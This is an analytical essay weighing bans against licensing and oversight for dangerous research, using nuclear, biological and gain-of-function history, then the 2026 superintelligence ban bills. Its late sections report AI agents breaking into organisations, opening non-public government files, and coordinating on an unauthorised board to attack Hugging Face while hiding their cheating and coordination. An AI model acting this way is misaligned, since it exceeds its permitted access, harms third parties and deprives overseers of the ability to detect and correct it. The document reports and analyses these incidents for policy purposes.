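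With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effects of the technology from those of the politics. Washington had other reasons to trust Russia more than China in the 1990s, and friendly governments also let their scientists meet. But contacts between experts can outlast official ones. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, Chinese and American specialists met near Beijing in July 2026 even though rivalry had derailed official cooperation.

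RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for AI but warns that technical help with safety could also improve a rival's capabilities. It suggests that sharing methods of managing risk or reporting incidents may be better. An illegal laboratory could learn from safety research that others published, but it could not ask them questions or report its own accidents without risking exposure. A covert state programme might exchange a little more information through scientists who also do legal work.

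### No measured value for m

Nobody appears to have measured m for any weapon or field of research. Measuring it would require counting the accidents in secret and open programmes and knowing how much comparable work each had done. The count for secret programmes is bound to be too low. The world might know much less about the Sverdlovsk accident if two pathologists had not held back some of their evidence. The comparison could also make secrecy look more dangerous than it is, because governments tend to do their most dangerous work in secret, and some of that work would be just as dangerous if done openly.

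The cases make an m above 1 plausible where staff handle hazardous material without understanding it, or where an accident threatens outsiders who need a warning, but they don't support any particular figure. Feynman's factor of nine measures speed, and his figure of a hundredth concerns how neutrons behave in water. If a ban cut the work by 90%, m would have to exceed 10 for the ban to backfire, and the evidence from Oak Ridge and Sverdlovsk falls far short of establishing that.

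The value of m also depends on which danger it is meant to measure. The Oak Ridge and Sverdlovsk cases concern accidents during the work, and secrecy can plainly affect those. If the main danger is that somebody will use the finished weapon, safer laboratories do little to reduce it. For example, the Hiroshima bomb would have killed just as many people if everyone at Oak Ridge had known how to store uranium safely.

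## When oversight does better than a ban

The argument that bans drive work underground assumes that licensing and inspection would reduce risk more than a ban, because they keep the work visible. Genetic engineering and nuclear energy have each had about half a century of oversight, with mixed results.

### Why anyone reports to a regulator

People doing forbidden work have nothing to gain by telling the authorities about it. Under a licensing system, applicants have to say where they will work, what they will do and what precautions they will take, and they can lose the licence if they lie.

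The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, uses grants in this way. Institutions that do genetic engineering with its money must report serious accidents and violations within 30 days. According to NIH (2026), they must immediately report even a possible exposure in a laboratory at one of the two highest safety levels. Anybody can request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. By contrast, the officials who covered up the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk had an incentive to hide it.

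A regulator who has read hundreds of applications knows what normal work looks like, so is more likely to notice an odd purchase or a missing result. Licence-holders may also help, because a company that has paid for expensive precautions has a motive to complain about a competitor that hasn't.

This kind of oversight works only on people who want something the regulator can give them, such as money, a good reputation or permission to sell a product. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons organisation, wanted none of these.

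### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 biologists first reported joining DNA from different species. They could put a gene from a frog or a human into a bacterium, which would copy the gene each time it divided. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some of the scientists feared they might accidentally create a new disease.

In July 1974, a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The moratorium was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the work and the letter called for a conference early the next year to reconsider.

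About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most experiments go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions would be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. The safest experiments needed only laboratory coats and a rule against eating at the bench, while the riskiest needed airlocks, showers, filtered air and bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory.

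The conference also kept a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet, because no existing laboratory could contain them safely enough. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes and cloning the genes for toxins.

An NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference, and in mid-1976 NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment and their own list of prohibited experiments. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot's 1983 insider account, reports that a workshop of experts agreed in June 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it a pathogen. After 18 months of drafts, hearings and public comments, NIH relaxed the rules in December 1978. It then revised them about every three months until August 1982, mostly to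 loosen them further.

Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, had wanted guidelines instead of a law partly because they were easier to change. He was probably right. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 alone, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If Congress had banned the technique in 1976, it might have had as much trouble agreeing to lift the ban.

The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, but Congressional Research Service (1982) told Congress that most companies had decided to follow them anyway. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with NIH, which promised to protect their trade secrets. Some asked NIH for approval to grow large batches of bacteria that made human insulin or growth hormone, though they did not legally need it.

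It is not clear how voluntary this compliance was. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* claims that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. No national law required them to, but a company hoping to sell insulin would eventually need the FDA's approval, so it had good reason not to antagonize the agency.

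Local governments could also step in. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, it recommended letting the work continue under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed.

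Not everybody followed the rules. In 1980 the American doctor Martin Cline carried out the first gene-transfer experiments on people in Italy and Israel. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) records that he was later censured for misleading regulators and lost access to NIH funding. Oversight, like a ban, can move work abroad, although this seems to have happened rarely. The guidelines also did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly applying genetic engineering to weapons in the same years.

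Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones in ten years without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard. This record is poor evidence that oversight prevents disasters, because the danger was probably much smaller than scientists had feared, and the record might have been just as good with no rules. The case is better evidence of how researchers and companies behave under oversight. Most worked openly under rules that took time and money to follow, and the rules became lighter as the evidence came in.

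NIH had a conflict of interest, as the biochemist Erwin Chargaff pointed out at the time, because it paid for most of the research it was regulating. In 1978 it expanded its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It also required two outsiders on every university's safety committee. These changes gave critics a voice, but the scientists' colleagues still did most of the reviewing.

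### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and subjects their other nuclear work to oversight. It leaves countries in charge of dangerous plants, which the consultants of 1946 wanted to give to an international authority. A country that admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can buy reactors and fuel more easily, and its neighbours have less reason to suspect it.

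For about twenty years, the inspectors visited the sites a country had declared, one at a time, and checked that the uranium and plutonium there matched the records. The agency had the legal authority to look further but seldom did. The system's designers had expected a cheating country to take material from a declared plant, because building and hiding a separate set of plants seemed too difficult.

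These checks missed Iraq's secret work on a bomb, because even a perfect check of a country's accounts can miss a factory left out of them. The Acronym Institute reports an estimate that Iraq might have had a weapon by late 1993 if nobody had found the programme.

The agency began reviewing its methods in 1991. Mayhew (2023) explains that the aim was to give credible assurance that a country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, which is much harder than confirming that its declared stocks are complete. When inspectors checked North Korea's first declaration in 1992, they quickly found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but other governments did not stop the programme.

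Some of the improvements needed no new agreement, according to PNNL, an American national laboratory. Others went into a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts it also has to report on:

- its uranium mines
- research on making nuclear fuel, even if no nuclear material is involved
- factories that make parts for enrichment equipment
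- exports of certain nuclear equipment.

Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. They compare what they find with satellite pictures, trade records and information from other governments. A country that cheats therefore needs a much more detailed cover story and has to keep all of it consistent.

If the agency finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared work, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counts 72 countries with this status at the end of 2020. The agency then adjusts its routine inspections to reflect the extra information, so openness can also make inspections less of a burden for a country.

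The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so the countries that cause the most concern can refuse it or leave. Iran began applying it in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, has suggested a stronger version for countries that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. It would include reports on a wider range of equipment and on exports that other governments have refused.

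The inspectors also depend on the countries they inspect, whose governments sit on the agency's board and pay for its work. By the IAEA's own account, its budget barely grew in real terms during the review of the 1990s.

Better inspections cannot stop a country from learning skills through legal work that it can later use to build a bomb. A power station typically runs on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. Yet producing power-station fuel already takes more than half the effort of reaching weapons grade, because it removes so much of the unwanted uranium. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60% at a plant that inspectors were visiting. Other governments knew roughly how close Iran was to weapons-grade material, but that did not give them more time to respond.

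A ban on national enrichment plants would have left Iran much further from a bomb. It would also have stopped countries such as Japan and the Netherlands from making their own reactor fuel, and few governments in the 1960s were willing to accept that.

### Virus research: pause, review, prohibition

The United States has twice restricted funding for gain-of-function research on viruses, and replaced its rules several times in between. In these experiments, scientists alter a microbe in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn which natural strains to watch for. Debate over this work became heated in 2011, when two laboratories reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

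In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. NIH soon exempted some projects it considered important for public health, so even a narrow pause had covered work that officials wanted to continue.

In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing individual projects before funding them. Few projects reached the reviewers, partly because the agency considering a grant first had to decide that the work was dangerous enough to refer.

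The system relied heavily on researchers to report what they had found. In 2016 NIH let the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, continue funding coronavirus experiments in Wuhan on the condition that it report immediately if an altered virus grew much better than the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had not promptly reported that one altered virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth said it had included the result in an annual report in 2018. The altered virus was too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source, but the dispute shows how late a regulator can learn about a surprising result.

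A broader review policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, which took them more than fourteen months. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the result the first explicit prohibition on such work.

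The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for experiments that seek, or run a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If such an outcome is only a possible result of an experiment, an independent body will review the experiment and recommend whether to fund it.

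This prohibition needs a lot of oversight to work. Each researcher who applies for money must state in writing whether the project falls under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who doesn't can lose federal funding for up to five years.

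These terms give researchers mixed incentives. Reporting a worrying result ends the experiment under the prohibition, whereas a licensing system might let the scientist continue with better precautions. Some scientists will therefore be tempted to describe a borderline result as harmless, and the threat of losing five years' funding will deter them only if they think they might be caught. Colleagues may have a reason to report them, because the policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which can reward people who expose fraud against the government.

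The policy does not make the research illegal, and according to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would take a new law. Universities that receive federal money must report such work each year, but a company with no federal money is only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that previous policies had not covered non-federal research either. The gap is therefore old, but the prohibition gives scientists a new reason to use it. They could do so openly, so the research would move to private funding rather than continue in secret.

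Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued for oversight in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, saying that the country should pay for safe facilities and training rather than risk losing research on disease. Scientists cannot yet submit borderline projects for the new review. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), work that NIH has already flagged stays paused until the review body exists and agencies have published guidance, which is due in mid-November 2026.

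In August 2026 NIH also proposed to replace its old recombinant DNA guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would add natural disease-causing microbes and toxins to the research covered and reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. Together with July's prohibition, the new guidelines would give American biology a system much like the one in the Asilomar statement, with a few experiments forbidden and graded oversight of the rest.

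This history does not show whether pausing or reviewing the research was safer. The unresolved argument over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory drove much of the political change. One drawback of the repeated changes is that a laboratory that expects the rules to change again has less reason to invest in following them.

### An illustrative comparison

The following figures are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. Set the risk without any rule at 100.

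Under a ban, 10% of the work continues in secret, and each unit of it is m times as dangerous as before. If the original risk was 100, the remaining risk is 10m. Under oversight, developers do 98% of the work with a license, at 0.3 times its former risk, and hide the other 2%, which is also m times as dangerous as before. The remaining risk is 98 × 0.3 + 2m, or 29.4 + 2m.

| Danger multiplier | Risk under the ban | Risk under oversight |
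|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 20 | about 33 |
| m = 5 | 50 | about 39 |

The ban is better if secret work is twice as dangerous, and oversight is better if it is five times as dangerous. Neither policy backfires in either case. The two policies do equally well when secret work is about 3.7 times as dangerous (m ≈ 3.7).

More generally, let r again be the residual share under a ban, h the share of the work that developers hide under oversight, and s the fraction of the original risk that remains in licensed work. Oversight leaves less risk if r is greater than h and

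m > s(1 − h) / (r − h)

The answer is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Oversight is safer if m exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 |
| Licensing only halves the risk of licensed work (s = 0.5) | 6.1 |
| Legal work provides cover, so 5% is hidden under oversight (h = 0.05) | 5.7 |
| Better enforcement cuts secret work under the ban to 5% (r = 0.05) | 9.8 |
| The same 2% continues in secret under either policy (r = h = 0.02) | No value of m |

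The last row is the most important. In that case, the secret work is equally dangerous under both policies, and oversight adds the risk of the licensed work. Oversight can be safer only if it attracts people who would otherwise have worked in secret. The biotechnology companies of the early 1980s might have hidden their work under a ban and accepted oversight instead, though many would presumably have obeyed a ban or moved abroad. Biopreparat's managers would have kept their work secret under either policy.

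The comparison leaves out the benefits of the work. At m = 2 the ban is safer by about 13 points, but it stops 90% of the research, and a government might accept the extra risk in exchange for new medicines. Like the earlier sums, these can mislead if there could be no recovery from a single accident. Licensed work causes most of the remaining risk under oversight, whether m is 2 or 5.

### Conditions that favour each

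| Condition | Favours | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The work has valuable lawful uses | Oversight | Recombinant DNA, which gave diabetics human insulin |
| People can notice the harm and reverse it | Oversight | Leaks from permitted uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, which monitoring stations can detect |
| The regulator is competent | Oversight | NIH in 1977–82, which changed its rules as evidence came in |
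| Developers gain from being lawful | Oversight | Countries that accept the Additional Protocol to reassure their neighbours |
| One failure would be irreversible | Ban | Mirror organisms, which could spread with few natural enemies |
| Nobody knows a safe method | Ban | The experiments that the Asilomar scientists put off |
| There are few lawful uses | Ban | Blinding lasers |
| The activity is easy to see | Ban | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere |

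The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because fallout drifts across borders, where other countries can detect it. The treaty left underground tests legal, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell them from earthquakes. Both countries then moved their testing underground and continued at a similar pace, so the ban stopped most of the fallout but not the development of new weapons.

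The conditions often conflict. Gain-of-function research may help with vaccines, and a ban would be hard to enforce because a small laboratory can do the work and it looks much like ordinary virology. Both points favour oversight. But an escaped virus could start a pandemic that nobody can reverse, which favours a ban. Reasonable people can weigh these points differently, which may help explain why American policy has kept changing.

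One option is to ban only the part of a field where the case for a ban is strongest. A mirror organism would be a microbe built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. None has yet been made. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making one, argued that no one should do so unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue, since these cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs. The American policy of 2026 treats the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so it cannot receive federal funding.

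## Ban or oversight for superintelligent AI

In September 2026, American and British legislators introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. Neither had become law by early December. Over the same months, several AI companies promised closer oversight of their own work, and one chief executive called for slower development but opposed a ban.

### What the proposals would forbid

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement gave the campaign a demand and an unusually mixed group of supporters. Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, among the signatories. But the statement is very short and leaves the legal definition, penalties and enforcement to others.

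The American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act fills those gaps, though its sponsors changed the definition within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. By 23 September, when they introduced the bill with a press release (reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), the AI had to exceed human abilities across "most domains". Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. The later wording is narrower, since current models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks.

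The bill has three layers:

- Nobody could ever develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Nobody could develop a system with any of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.
- Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and its safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy a system.

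The first two of these are bans, and the third is a moratorium that ends in licensing. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the department would adjust each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more computing than that, so the pause would stop work at every leading AI company.

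The department could inspect models, order companies to disconnect or disable them, and seize assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the sponsors' "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

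ControlAI drafted the British bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a superintelligence as an AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", which Mondaq takes to be resources and inputs that could contribute to a superintelligence, whereas the American precursors are abilities of the system itself.

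Both bills would commit their governments to seeking an international ban. Miotti, whose group also advised on the American bill, considers this essential. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report, quotes him as saying that a national law does not solve the problem of someone building superintelligence elsewhere. He would start with agreements between pairs of countries. He wants work on other AI for defence, science and business to continue.

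In late 2026 the American bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee. They lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation in the next one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will have a majority in the new Congress, but Trump can veto whatever it passes, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out. Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he was using the word as a new name for AI in general, so he may not have been answering the bill's sponsors.

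The British bill's prospects are no better. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government does not think a ban is the right approach. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reports that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to press for restrictions again in a debate on 26 October. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would get little further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

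### Would the work move to China?

Castro argues in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that "nations that restrict inquiry fall behind". Raus similarly predicts in Townhall that China would ignore an American ban. Both object that a ban would shift development to other countries, whether or not those countries worked in secret.

Supporters of a ban have two replies. Their bills would have the government pursue treaties, and the American one would also use export controls to slow other countries down. They also think China has its own reason to agree, because superintelligence would threaten its government too. The second reply works only if Chinese leaders see the same danger, since an American ban gives them an opportunity if they think superintelligence is controllable.

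The strength of this objection depends on how long the restriction lasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it is not very strong, because the American lead over China is large enough and other ways of slowing China are effective enough. That is a reasonable answer for a pause of a year or two, but a permanent ban that only one country kept would eventually erase any lead.

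Castro also says today's systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". This claim was always debatable, and it became much harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to.

### Would the ban cover today's systems?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait.

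Schlangen's reading looks correct. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. People could argue over whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating the research, but as Schlangen says, the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

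The sponsors would probably accept much of this, because they want to stop some current work. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build more advanced successors without human input. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" covering only that. The objection is therefore stronger against the policy's name than against the policy itself, because someone who hears "ban on superintelligence" will think of a future machine, while the bill would also remove systems companies use now.

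The bill's wording also creates a more practical problem. It would forbid possessing a system with a precursor trait, and people could go to prison for reckless as well as deliberate violations. A company that tested its model and found such a trait would have produced evidence against itself. It might then test less or conceal the result, much as an American virologist may be tempted to describe a borderline result as harmless. The argument that a ban drives work underground is most plausible here, because companies that already have such systems would only have to stop looking for the traits. A period in which companies could report them without punishment would reduce the temptation.

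The British definition avoids naming abilities that today's models have, but it is hard to apply before something goes wrong, because nobody can safely test whether a system would defeat the authorities by letting it try. In practice the British government would have to rely on its powers over precursors, which would raise the same arguments about what to include.

A limit on computing power is much easier to apply because, like the 1946 proposal to forbid uranium mines, it doesn't require inspectors to determine the owner's intentions. But it also stops large systems that are harmless, and it misses dangerous ones that need less computing power.

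### Who would prove that it was safe?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, raised a different objection to the October statement. Under its terms, the prohibition would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe. Ball argued that they could hardly establish this unless somebody worked on superintelligence, so the ban would need an authorised institution to do the work. That institution would have a monopoly on an extremely powerful technology, which Ball saw as a danger in itself.

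The objection applies to a moratorium that ends on proof of safety, but not to the American bill's ban on superintelligence, which is permanent and requires no proof. The moratorium's supporters can answer that scientists could learn a great deal from weaker systems first, and could discover that they still did not understand superintelligence without building it.

The 1946 consultants wanted an institution of this kind because they expected an agency that only enforced prohibitions to fall behind. A department that policed a permanent ban on superintelligence might also fall behind within a few years.

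### The oversight that exists

The European Union has some of the strongest oversight powers. Under the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and make a company withdraw a model. The American bill uses the same threshold but would halt work there instead of adding duties. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, so it is less clear how far the Commission's powers cover a company's own experiments.

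Federal oversight in the United States is mostly voluntary. In June Trump signed an order setting up a process for developers to voluntarily show models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

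Some states have gone further. Illinois has passed an AI audit law, and California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Such documents can be misleading. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the California law but keeps another that it treats as the real one.

The companies' most interesting promise is to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic pledged this in September, and OpenAI then made a similar pledge. Six METR researchers have been working with Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. Mowshowitz says the evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Governments have refused to admit arms inspectors for a similar reason.

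### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed earlier calls for a pause because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind over the summer, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because of the attack by OpenAI's agents. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He calls for embedded evaluators, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible.

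On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
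- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The last principle is a conditional ban, although Amodei does not call it one. If regulators set a low enough threshold and demanded enough proof of safety, it could stop development as completely as the pause in the American bill. He does not specify the threshold or the standard of proof, so it is impossible to say how strict the ban would be.

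Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if they came to believe otherwise.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that supporters of a ban and several safety researchers replied within a day or so. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The length of the waiting period supports his point, since a company would have to go through about four 90-day waits, or about six 60-day waits, to gain one extra year, even if each wait delayed the next model by its full length. The real delay would be shorter because the company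 could carry on with its older models in the meantime. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days, though the company has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, have a more basic objection. They argue that approving models one at a time cannot work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Regulators would still issue approvals, and companies would go on as before with official backing. If they are right, this counts against both Amodei's fifth principle and the licensing half of the American bill, which depends on the same tests.

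Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. His criticism is of the company, and the proposals could be sound regardless. But it matters more for this plan than for most, because the plan depends on companies admitting evaluators in good faith.

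Miotti objects that slowing AI development does not reduce the danger from the system that is eventually built. That is true only if researchers cannot use the extra time to make the system safer.

### Did lawful work stay visible?

The AI incidents of 2026 are a useful test of the claim that legal work stays visible, because the companies were developing and testing their models legally. The dates come from the companies themselves.

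| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | First disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | In a review after OpenAI's disclosure in July | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian government portal | June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |

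The developers missed all three at first. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and at least a month to find out about the Australian files. No regulator discovered any of them. The underground argument also does not cover this kind of concealment, in which software was hiding things from the company that ran it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and their coordination. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that such behaviour could become harder to detect as models improve.

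Once OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack, however, outsiders learned a great deal. On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published reports on it. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own tests and find its three break-ins. Under a ban, Hugging Face would still have noticed an intruder, but an illegal laboratory could not have invited investigators in and would have had good reason to keep quiet.

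Disclosure was slower in the Australian case. OpenAI learned in August that its agent had opened the files and told the government on 10 September, between ten days and about six weeks later. It may have needed that time to work out what the agent had done. But it also had no public announcement to answer, whereas in July Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Two incidents at one company are not enough to show that developers are open only when they have to be, but they do show that a developer can obey the law and still leave a government unaware for weeks that somebody's software has been in its files.

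This kind of visibility depends less on whether the technology is legal than on what the law requires. A rule requiring companies to report a break-in within a few days would have changed the Australian case. Embedded evaluators might have changed it too, if they had been free to tell the government themselves. But the bill's prison sentences for possessing a system that can hack would have given OpenAI a strong reason not to publish the Hugging Face reports.

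The disclosures did not satisfy people inside the industry either. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that current employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. A company that wanted to continue in secret after a ban would need employees like these to stay silent.

### Where the sides part

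Amodei and the people who want a ban largely agree on how bad a failure could be. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Castro, by contrast, regards such fears as speculation. If he is right, a ban would give up medical and scientific progress for nothing, and ordinary audits would be enough.

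Amodei and the advocates of a ban disagree about whether anyone knows how to build superintelligent AI safely, or soon will. Amodei says that with the right choices, developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out in time if it were false. The incidents of 2026 showed that leading companies could not reliably control the systems they had, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because a company that survives an accident can fix the faults it reveals.

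They also disagree about whether rivals would join. In June Anthropic said it would support a pause if well-resourced laboratories in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei later called a pause undesirable, which is hard to reconcile with that statement, and Mowshowitz has asked him to say plainly whether he would want one that included everybody. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that they will talk about accidents but is far from a promise to stop.

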